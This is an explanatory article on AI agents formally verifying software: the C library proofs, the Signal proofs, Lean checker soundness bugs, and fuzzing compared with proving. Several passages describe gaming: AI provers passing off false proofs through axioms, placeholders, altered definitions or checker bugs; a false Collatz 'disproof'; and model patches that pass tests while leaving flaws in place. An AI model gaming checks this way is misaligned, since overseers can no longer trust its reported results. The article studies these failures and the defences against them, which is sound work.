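A more traditional project shows the saving. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about the C source code of parts of liblzma, a decompression library. Each of its 22 theorems has its own precondition and postcondition. AI agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people controlled the models and specifications, and the agents made only the revisions people had approved. This oversight was necessary because each theorem holds only if callers meet its precondition. If an agent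 had added the condition that an input is never empty without approval, the proof might have become easier, but the theorem would no longer have covered empty inputs. This was a real risk, because the work exposed undefined behaviour (an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning) in one of the decoder's paths for empty input.

Claude also needs conditions for the functions inside a harness program, because nobody can prove 18,000 instructions safe all at once. Nobody has to trust these conditions, since Claude must prove that the program meets them. Suppose Claude proves that `archive_next` is safe as long as the archive is not empty. To finish the theorem about the whole program, it then has to prove that the harness never calls `archive_next` on an empty archive. If the harness can make such a call, the proof fails. A badly chosen condition can waste Claude's time, but it can't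 weaken the final theorem, which doesn't include it.

The liblzma theorems do have the advantage that they apply to any program that meets the preconditions, and they include part of what the functions should compute. A harness theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. A harness can also discard inputs before they reach the library. If its first line returns for any block that doesn't begin with the letters "PK", the theorem is true of those blocks only because the parser never runs on them.

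### What happens when a proof gets stuck

Suppose the parser records the position of each document in a table with room for 1,000 entries, and n is the number of documents it has read so far. Claude has to prove that n is less than 1,000 whenever the parser is about to write an entry. If Claude has only established that n is not negative, it can't yet complete the proof.

There may be a good argument that Claude has not yet found. Perhaps `archive_open` rejects every archive that declares more than 1,000 documents, and `archive_next` never reads more than the declared number. Claude then has to state both facts and show that they hold from the opening of the archive to the line that writes the entry. Or perhaps the parser never checks the number, in which case the claim is false and an archive with 1,001 documents overwrites whatever lies after the table.

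Claude can find out by building such an archive and running the harness on it. If the harness crashes, Claude changes the source code, recompiles the program and resumes the proof. Most of the earlier work can be reused because the fix changes only a few functions, although some instructions will have moved to new addresses.

Either way, others can check the result without trusting Claude, because it is a proof that Rocq accepts or an input that crashes the program. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that he trusts a bug report much more than a claim that somebody has verified a system, because a person can understand and review a bug report. Three weeks before the study appeared, Tolmach and Klaus explained that formal work finds so many bugs because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about what the code does and assumes.

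Sometimes the mistake is in the machine model instead. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify the compiled kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would crash it, and one in the standard RISC-V model their proof relied on. A wrong model can make a true theorem impossible to prove, but it can also allow a proof of a false one, in which case there is no stuck proof to reveal the error.

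### The bugs

The loop found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One of them, now catalogued as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. A large fuzzing programme had been testing these libraries all that time with the same harnesses, so the new discoveries came from the method rather than from better test programs.

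The clearest example is a flaw in a decompressor that appears only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers mostly use inputs of a few kilobytes, because they can run thousands of those a second. If a decompressor handles 200 MB a second, a fuzzer can try only ten 20 MB inputs a second, and nearly all random changes to a compressed file make the decompressor reject it long before the end. The length of the input hardly matters for a proof, because Claude has to find an invariant for the decompression loop and show that every iteration preserves it. An attacker can easily send an input this long, since 20 MB is the size of an ordinary email attachment.

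Finding a bug protects nobody until it is repaired, and the repairs deserve as much scrutiny as the proofs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no wrong change to the program's behaviour, and few repairs did both. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Sometimes they subtly changed what the application did.

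Those models are older than the best current ones, but their failures show what a proof adds. If a patch fixes two of three vulnerable paths and the harness can reach the third, the proof still can't be completed. The same happens if a patch adds a check that handles only the tests' inputs, because the theorem covers every input. The proof does not protect against changes in behaviour, though. To repair the table with 1,000 entries, a model might make the parser ignore every document after the thousandth. The program would then exit normally on every input, and the theorem would be true. But an attacker could hide a malicious file in position 1,001. A virus scanner built on this parser would miss the file, but a different unpacking program would still extract it. Someone who knows the library therefore still has to read each patch.

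The theorem has also been proved only for the repaired program. It may be false for the code users run until the library's maintainers accept the patch and users install it.

### How 391 lines of code led to 630,000 lines of proof

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 750,000 per harness. One of the smaller libraries is cJSON, which reads and writes JSON, a text format that agents commonly use for tool calls. The proof for 391 lines of its code is about 630,000 lines long, or roughly 1,600 lines for each line of C.

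Part of the reason is that the proof is about instructions. Consider a line of C that moves past a quotation mark:

```c
if (buf[i] == '"') i++;
```

On RISC-V, this line of C takes about five instructions. The program adds i to the buffer's address, loads the byte at that address, loads the code for a quotation mark, compares the two and, if they match, adds one to i. For each instruction, the proof must show what the registers (the processor's small working stores) contain afterwards and that everything else is unchanged. For the load from the buffer, it must also show that the address lies inside the buffer, which may depend on facts from hundreds of instructions earlier. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, so at that rate this line of C needs about 165 lines of proof.

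The rest of the explanation is that the program contains much more than those 391 lines. cJSON calls the C library to convert text such as "3.14" into a number and to allocate memory for every value it reads. The C library also sets up the process before cJSON runs. All of that code is in the compiled file, and a mistake anywhere in it could crash the program. The cJSON proof is almost as long as the average proof even though it covers so little of cJSON's own code, so most of its length probably comes from code and reasoning that the programs share.

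Verifiers can reuse work on these common parts. The models of the processor and of a Linux process are the same for every library, as is musl's source code. Verifiers can reuse a theorem about musl's memory allocator for every program that allocates memory, but the theorem has to hold wherever the allocator is in memory, because its address differs between programs. For each new library, they then only have to reason about its own functions and how the harness calls them.

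The harness proofs are short compared with the xv6 proof. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is 183 lines per instruction, more than five times as many as the harness proofs. The xv6 researchers had to handle several processor cores sharing memory, and they built their whole framework from scratch in the same 102 days.

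Nobody will read 180 million lines, which would take almost six years at one line a second. The proof checker does read them, and to it a clumsy proof is as good as an elegant one. (Keles puts the output of the project at a billion lines. He doesn't explain the difference from 180 million.)

An AI prover under pressure to finish a proof that no person will read could use an unproved axiom or exploit a bug in the proof checker. Keles notes that mathematicians now discuss such exploits whenever an AI system produces an important proof in Lean, and that they use a separate tool to compare the finished theorem with the intended one. Rocq has a built-in command that lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, so anyone can check for hidden axioms. A bug in the checker is harder to rule out, but it doesn't directly help an attacker, who still needs a flaw in the library. The false proof's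 only effect would be that defenders stopped looking for one.

### Proving that the output is right

A parser that rejected every input would satisfy most harness theorems. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a theorem about normal exits misses them for the same reason. Anthropic and Theorem therefore also tried two proofs of functional correctness, which required more than a fuzz harness.

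In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. The document is short and exact. For example, it requires that the first two bytes of a file, read as one number, be a multiple of 31. The usual first two bytes make 30,876, which is 31 × 996. A file ends with a checksum made of two running sums, both modulo 65,521. The first sum starts at 1 and adds each byte of the original data. The second starts at 0 and adds the updated first sum after each byte. For a file that contains only the letter "a", whose code is 97, both sums are 98.

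A decompressor that skipped the checksum would never crash because of it, so a harness theorem would not reveal the omission, but a proof of conformity would fail. Checking the checksum protects users from accepting a damaged file as good, but not from a malicious file, because an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for any data. Proving conformity also requires somebody to translate the English of the RFC into logic and check the translation, which is specification work that the harnesses had avoided. There is less of this work for formats with a precise public standard.

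Python has no such standard, and its behaviour is largely whatever CPython, the usual interpreter, does. For the second proof, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and a formal description of what programs in that subset mean. It then used the verifier Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the description. To check whether the description matched the real language, the team generated more than 1.7 million random Python programs and ran each on both interpreters, according to OpenNET. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the team traced the differences in the remaining 850 or so to known edge cases.

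Since the interpreter provably follows the description, every program on which it agrees with CPython is also evidence that the description is right. The proof also covers programs that nobody ran, so the interpreter follows the description on those too.

The team also planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, while the proof caught all seven. Seven bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and the proof's perfect score is not very surprising, because a sound verifier cannot accept a program with a bug that changes behaviour the description covers. The test mainly shows that the description was detailed enough to cover all seven bugs, and that random testing missed most of them even though it can run millions of programs. If the description itself had contained a mistake, the proof would still have succeeded, and only the comparison with CPython could have exposed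 the mistake.

An interpreter is a good target for verification because agents often write and run short Python programs to do a calculation or edit a file. A hostile program might exploit a flaw in the interpreter to take over the process that runs the program. A correct interpreter prevents this, but it still carries out harmful instructions that it has permission to follow.

### What an attacker could still use

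The harness theorems hold under conditions that most real machines don't meet. For each condition, the table gives an example of an attack that the condition leaves open.

| Condition in the theorem | An attack outside it |
|---|---|
| The program makes only the harness's calls | An application calls a faulty function that the harness never uses |
| The input is under 64 MiB | A 5 GB file makes a 32-bit count of its bytes wrap round |
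| There is one thread | A second thread changes a length after the first has checked it |
| The program is statically linked, with all its code in one file | An application loads a different, faulty C library when it starts |
| The process has a fixed amount of memory | A busy server refuses a request for memory that the model always grants, and the program uses the missing buffer |
| The processor is a RISC-V chip that works as modelled | The same source code behaves differently on x86 |
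| The process exits normally | The parser returns a wrong file name, and the agent overwrites the wrong document |

The first condition is the easiest to overlook in a headline about 123 verified libraries. The project covers about two harnesses per library, and the average harness uses fewer than half of its library's functions. People run harnesses only for testing, but an agent that unpacks an archive runs a different program, which makes its own calls to the same library. The theorem applies to that program only if somebody shows that the harness also makes all of those calls. Otherwise, the program needs its own proof.

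The choice of processor matters because most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and load glibc when the program starts. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this, as Leip notes in the announcement of Zellic's x86 proof. In C, whether a plain `char` can be negative depends on the platform. Its values run from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux and from −128 to 127 on x86. If a parser uses a `char` from the input as an index into a table with 256 entries, the proof for RISC-V succeeds because every index is in range. On x86, the byte 255 becomes −1, and the parser reads memory in front of the table. Many libraries also contain faster routines written for x86, which the compiler leaves out of a RISC-V program.

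Repeating the proofs for x86 would take much more work. Leip estimates that a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching the first line of its own code as one with musl on RISC-V. The restriction to one thread looks easier to lift because the xv6 proof already covers several cores.

For someone who runs agents on an ordinary x86 server, then, the repaired bugs are more useful today than the theorems. A missing check in C source code usually causes the same flaw on every processor. Once the fix reaches the installed version of libexpat, every program that uses it is safer on any chip. The theorems become directly useful when somebody verifies the program that people install.

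Anthropic sells the model and Theorem sells verification, so both have an interest in the result, and outside checks would be valuable. The published reactions are mostly about the approach. Leip, whose own firm is building a similar system, credits the study with "significant strides". Keles approves of proving compiled programs, because it leaves less to trust, and commends the project for stating its limits. But he thinks the part that must still be trusted, the models of the processor and of a Linux process, is very large and needs its own validation. Neither reports rerunning the proofs.

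Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the verified property and what has that property. He writes that people used to accept the phrase for systems such as seL4, which had gone through extensive peer review and served as a basis for other verified systems. He argues that the volume of AI-written proofs now strains these ways of checking. For cJSON, the accurate claim is that a test program built from it exits normally on every input under 64 MiB, in a model of a single-threaded RISC-V process with fixed memory.

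Rerunning such a proof takes computing time but little expertise. It requires the proof files, the exact compiled program and the right version of Rocq. It is harder to judge whether the machine model is accurate and whether the harness calls the functions that matter. The xv6 researchers have made their kernel's proof easy to rerun by publishing all of it with the exact version of the source code it covers.

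## Proving a protocol's security down to machine code

A messaging program that sent every message unencrypted could still satisfy a harness theorem, because it would exit normally. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published AlphaProof Code, a system for proving security properties themselves, such as that someone who controls the network cannot read or forge messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. Variants of this protocol encrypt conversations in Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger (Antipov, 2026, *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*).

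### What the protocol has to guarantee

Suppose Ana and Ben exchange messages through a server that an attacker controls. The attacker can copy, alter or drop any message and insert new ones. Their phones begin with a handshake called PQXDH, which combines long-term identity keys with freshly generated ones to give both phones the same secret. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys throughout the conversation.

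Authentication means that when Ben's phone accepts a message as Ana's, Ana's phone really sent it.

Forward secrecy protects old messages if an attacker later steals the keys. In a simplified ratchet, each phone puts its current key through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The phone then uses the result as the key for the next message and deletes the old key. An attacker who copies the key for message 50 can calculate the keys for messages 51 and 52, but not the key for message 49. Even if the design is sound, this protection fails if the program doesn't delete its old keys.

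Post-compromise security protects messages sent after an attacker has stolen the keys. The one-way function can't do this alone, because the attacker can run it forwards too. The phones therefore regularly exchange values made from fresh random numbers and mix the result into the key. If an attacker copied Ana's keys on Monday and has since lost access to her phone, Tuesday's random number makes the stolen keys useless for reading later messages. The protection fails if the attacker is still on the phone, because they can copy the new number as well. It can also fail if the attacker used Monday's keys to impersonate Ana, because they may then be able to take her place in the exchange.

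All of these properties assume that Ana has Ben's real identity key. When Symbolic Software (2026), which makes the protocol analyser Verifpal, modelled an attacker who could replace both people's identity keys in transit, all six properties it tested failed. Users have to compare their keys through another channel or rely on a check like the automatic one that Signal added in August 2026. AlphaProof Code did not examine that check.

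### Symbolic and computational proofs

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. *ProVerif Verification*, positive-intentions' documentation of another Signal implementation, explains that the attacker can intercept, change and send messages but cannot break the encryption. The proof models decryption as a rule that gives the contents of an encrypted message to anyone who has both the message and its key, and there is no other way to decrypt it. If the attacker has message m encrypted with key k1, and k1 encrypted with k2, then learning k2 reveals k1 and therefore m. To prove m secret, a verifier shows that no sequence of permitted steps gives the attacker k1 or k2.

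Such proofs find mistakes in how a protocol combines its parts, but real ciphers have properties that the rules leave out. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. In the usual encoding of text, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so an attacker who can't read "pay 100" could turn it into "pay 900". A symbolic model that assumes perfect encryption doesn't include this attack. Real protocols prevent it by adding an authentication code to each message.

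In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with limited computing power. The proof puts an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success, which is never zero because the attacker might guess the key. An attacker who makes 2^60 guesses at a random 128-bit key has a 2^−68 chance of finding it, or about one in 3 × 10^20.

To bound the chance that a cleverer attack succeeds, a verifier shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its building blocks, such as the cipher. If an attacker has at most a 2^−100 chance of breaking the cipher for one message, the chance of breaking it for at least one of a million messages is at most a million times that, or about 2^−80. The theorem assumes that the cipher is secure, so if somebody finds a way to break it, the theorem remains true but no longer offers any protection.

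AlphaProof Code's provers produced both computational and symbolic proofs. The computational proofs cover the handshake and the Triple Ratchet, but only against attackers without a quantum computer, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. The proofs therefore give weaker support for Signal's security against quantum attackers than against today's attackers.

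### The four parts of AlphaProof Code

People first stated the security properties in Lean with help from a specification agent. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 contributed to the drafts. People reviewed every specification because AI-written ones often don't match the intended properties.

The next part is a machine model for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. The team compiled libsignal with the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting machine code instead of the source code.

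A team of autonomous AI provers running on Gemini then wrote the proofs, which had to connect the machine instructions to the protocol. If the program sends exactly the messages the protocol prescribes in every situation, an attacker watching the network learns nothing beyond what the security proof allows. Reusing an old key even once would invalidate this argument.

Finally, a gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirmed it against the specification that people had approved.

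Five people ran the project, which took four weeks. The provers wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to verify 560 kilobytes of machine code, or some 140,000 instructions. That is roughly 46 lines per instruction, only somewhat more than in the fuzz-harness proofs, although the properties are much harder to prove.

The proof has 250 lines for each of the roughly 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and machine model, so people have far less to read than if they had to check the proof too. An outsider reading 100 trusted lines an hour would still need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

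### Two old bugs and fifteen gaps

To test the system, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the program. One made the program save an insecure session state. The other disrupted the check of a public key when two people reconnected. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

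This is better evidence than a failed proof, because it shows that the specification excludes what the bug allows. But the team chose both bugs, and two are too few to show how often the specifications would expose an unknown flaw.

The provers found no new flaws in the parts of libsignal that they covered, but they found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, the Triple Ratchet's predecessor. These were mistakes in the human-written mathematics, not in Signal's code. Researchers had relied on careful reading to check that analysis, so the finding is a good argument for machine-checked proofs in cryptography generally.

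### What the Signal proofs leave out

The program under test was libsignal-cli, a small command-line program the team built around version 0.105.4 of libsignal. It sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, but nobody uses it for real conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the team expects the results to apply to the mobile apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged.

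The proofs also exclude key generation. If a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could calculate Ana's keys and read everything, and the theorems would still hold. The proofs don't cover group chats, leaks through timing or power use, or accounts with several devices either. The last omission matters in practice. Antipov points to an attack that links an outsider's device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography.

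The analysis did not cover WhatsApp's software, although the news site 9to5Mac credited it in a headline with proving WhatsApp's encryption secure. Antipov mentions an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web's version of the protocol.

Chaudhuri's team describe these as the first proofs that connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Each qualifier in that claim matters, because other researchers had already verified protocols at the machine-code level. In a doctoral thesis, Nasrabadi (2025) presented CryptoBap, a framework for proving security properties of protocol implementations directly on ARM and RISC-V machine code.

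Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's Rust source code. Lean's developers are running it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. If the Signal Shot team writes its own specifications, comparing them with AlphaProof Code's would be a valuable check, since two teams are less likely to make the same mistake about what Signal should guarantee.

### How an AI prover can cheat

AlphaProof Code needs a gatekeeper because a file can build successfully in Lean without proving what it appears to prove. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates this with seven tiny files that all build. One actually proves that 2 + 2 = 4, while the other six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is a prime number.

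| Trick | How the false result gets through | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Added axiom | The file declares "2 + 2 = 5" as something to assume without proof | Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem |
| Unfinished step | A placeholder, `sorry`, stands where the proof should be | The same list, and a warning during the build |
| Smaller number system | The only number is 0, so "4" and "5" are both names for 0 | Reading the statement |
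| Altered addition | The plus sign adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Altered definition | The definition of a prime omits that it must be at least 2 | Reading the definition |
| Checking switched off | A debugging option lets a false step past the proof checker | Checking the stored proof again in a separate program |

The altered definitions are the most dangerous for security proofs. Every automatic check, including a second proof checker, accepted Sonny's three examples because the proofs were valid for the statements in the files. A prover could do the same in a proof about Signal by redefining the attacker as somebody who never sees a message, which would make secrecy easy to prove while leaving the theorem's name unchanged.

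A gatekeeper stops this by keeping the approved statement and all its definitions in files that the prover cannot change. Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator that does this, and they recommend it for proofs that may be dishonest. It compares the prover's theorem with the approved one and rejects any axiom that is not on a short list, since ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. It also has the proof rechecked outside the process that ran the prover's code, so a prover cannot get a false proof accepted just by switching off the original check.

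The prover still needs some freedom. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), the researchers let an agent work on everything except the executable code, the contracts of its functions and the trusted library, which it could not change. The agent could add definitions, but it had to prove how each one related to the fixed ones. It once relied on a false intermediate specification, which it corrected after a machine-checked counterexample. The finished proof had about half as many lines as a human-written one.

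Someone must still read the statement that passed the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 290 recent theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

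### When the proof checker is wrong

A gatekeeper is only as reliable as its proof checker. A soundness bug makes a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports periodic soundness bugs in Coq (now Rocq), but none in Lean 3's proof checker in that version's entire history.

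That record ended in 2026 with the help of AI models. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in Lean 4, the current version, that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean FRO, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The bug did not affect Comparator. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture before.

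Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent proof checker written in another language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the file exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's checker failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda inspected that part, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had just fixed. The false proof filled the part Lean didn't inspect with an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Lean bug could also defeat comparator.

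Kiran Gopinathan traced the trick to Lean's checker on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report. Kumar thinks the two bugs overlapped by coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The episode revived an old dispute about whether second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that the main one had missed. He compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Paulson works on Isabelle, a rival proof assistant, and admits that it has had soundness errors too.

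De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains some evidence against Paulson. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised cybersecurity AI system to search Lean's checker for more bugs. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these bugs to pass off a false theorem, so this is not quite the case Paulson asked for. But it suggests that an up-to-date second checker would usually stop an attack, because the attacker would need a single proof that exploits flaws in both checkers.

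*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Lean 4.35, which can recheck a proof inside a sandbox with several independent checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's original checker verified that proof, which leaves some circularity, because a flaw in the original checker could have let through a false proof about con-leche.

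The compiler and runtime beneath con-leche could also contain bugs, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows for another part of Lean. Because two different compilers are unlikely to have the same bug, the developers made a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm.

The size of proofs is becoming a problem for checking them. Con-leche checks Lean's mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. The Signal proofs are less than three times as long, so rechecking them should be manageable, although proofs about machine code may take longer per line. De Moura writes that the present method will not scale to the largest new projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. Anthropic and Theorem's 180 million lines are in Rocq, so Lean's new checkers cannot check them.

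Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI prover exploit such a bug without being asked. He supervised the work on con-leche, so he would probably have heard of a clear case. He has seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look devious. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. Its author bets that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems, whereas anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

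If a company automatically accepts any code that comes with a valid proof, an outside attacker could exploit a soundness bug more directly, by submitting a tool with a hidden flaw and a false proof that it has none. A security notice on Openwall (2026) compares the danger to a software supply chain attack, since a malicious package that a project depends on could plant the false proof. Such a company should check each submission with current versions of at least two checkers. It should also build the files in a sandbox, because Lean code can run commands while it builds, so a supposed proof could delete files before any checker runs.

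## Testing what the proof leaves out

A false proof that gets past a proof checker is a rare way for verified software to fail. Most of the flaws that people have found in such software were in ordinary code next to the verified part, or in something the proof took for granted. Suppose a team has proved the decompressor inside an archive parser correct. An attacker still has several places to look:

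- The neighbouring code may have no proof. The module that reads the archive's directory, for example, may be unverified.
- The trusted computing base may contain a bug, such as a language runtime that mishandles very large numbers.
- If the proof is about a separate model of the parser, the installed program may behave differently from the model.
- The specification may omit a property. If it sets no limit on memory, a tiny archive may be able to exhaust the machine.

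### When to test and when to prove

Testing before the proof removes the cheap bugs. A failed proof costs more than a failed test, because somebody has to work out whether the claim is false or merely hard to prove. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports that AI provers often spent days trying to prove false statements in Rocq. When told to look for a counterexample instead, they often found one immediately. This suggests the following order of work:

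1. Fuzz the program, have AI agents review the code, and fix what they find.
2. Write the specification and try to break it, both with random inputs and by asking a model for a counterexample.
3. Start the proof when these attempts stop succeeding.
4. Fuzz the complete program as users install it, concentrating on the places where verified code meets unverified code.

The first step works better with both fuzzers and AI reviewers than with either alone. Google's Project Zero compared two automatic searches of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, from April to September 2026. Big Sleep, an AI system that reviews new code every day, found 45 vulnerabilities, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, found 37. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) puts the overlap between the two at 25% and recommends using both. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023,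 also described in the paper, put the overlap at roughly 60%.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both searches missed, using a method that Category Labs describes for counting frogs in a pond. If one catch has n₁ frogs and a second has n₂, of which m were also in the first, the pond holds about n₁ × n₂ / m frogs. If a quarter of the distinct V8 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, the tools found 66 in total, about 16 of them in common. The estimated number of vulnerabilities is then 45 × 37 / 16, or about 104, which leaves 38 undiscovered. With an overlap of 60%, the same calculation leaves only about three. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but there may be some kinds of bug that neither tool can find.

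The last step needs different inputs from the first. Testers should test the proof's assumptions by using sizes close to the largest number a field can hold and files shorter than the length given in their headers, and by running the software on processors that the developers never used.

### The lean-zip experiment

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean. Ten AI agents built it and proved its central parts correct without human help. One of its main theorems concerns every block of data smaller than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level:

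decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April 2026 in which a researcher had a Claude agent attack the library over a weekend. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. The researcher also removed the optional links to the ordinary C version of zlib, so that Claude would test only the Lean code.

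Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six targets: the compressor and the unpacking code for each of five formats. It also ran tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known attacks against zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found four inputs that caused crashes, but no memory flaw in lean-zip's own code.

The agents had proved nothing about lean-zip's archive parser, which contained one of the two underlying bugs. The parser reads a document's compressed size from the zip file's directory and requests that many bytes without checking the size against the file's length. A 156-byte zip file that lists a document's compressed size as several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

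The other bug was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it uses 24 for its own records. If a zip file declares a size of 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23 on a 64-bit machine. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies the rest of the file into them. Every version of Lean 4 released by then had this flaw. A proof about lean-zip could not have exposed it, because Lean's logic treats an array of bytes as a mathematical object and does not model the runtime's arithmetic.

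Both attacks rely on the same unchecked number, so one comparison in the archive parser would have stopped them. The overflow would still have threatened other Lean programs. The researcher reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix pending.

The impressive lack of memory flaws in lean-zip's own code is probably due mostly to Lean, which is a memory-safe language. Claude, without knowing that the code was verified, similarly credited Lean's type system with ruling out the flaws that have affected zlib for decades. The theorem above doesn't explain the lack of flaws, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker sends whatever bytes are most likely to cause trouble.

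### Compilers and distributed systems

The best-known earlier case is CompCert, the verified C compiler. In 2011 Csmith's developers used their tool to test CompCert and a range of ordinary compilers. Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares what the compiled programs print. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in its verified optimisation passes. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that later fuzzing hadn't found any bugs in the verified parts either.

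*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examines where CompCert's known bugs were. Two were in the front end's rules for interpreting C, and a few were subtle semantic errors in the processor-specific parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The bugs in that stage are ordinary programming mistakes that systematic testing of every case should catch.

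Verified distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate to store data or agree on a result, had similar trouble. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed and tested three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The tools that check proofs had bugs too, and one reported success when the prover had crashed.

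### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

A missing check of this kind was also at issue in a 2026 public dispute about Cryspen, which writes verified cryptographic software. Its Rust library libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Late in 2025 the library produced wrong results on some platforms. Symbolic Software (2026) then submitted four sets of fixes for other flaws and questioned what "high assurance cryptography" meant.

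One of those flaws was in hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. It numbered messages with a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption depends on never using the same number twice with the same key. With one of the supported ciphers, repeating a number lets an eavesdropper recover the text. In another library, a single malformed message could crash the program.

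Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that verification can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. He stressed that the guarantee covers only the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release library, and that its users also have to trust the compiler and the verification tools. He wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and attributed one bug to a fallback routine he had written himself, which his test machines never ran, and another to an unverified wrapper.

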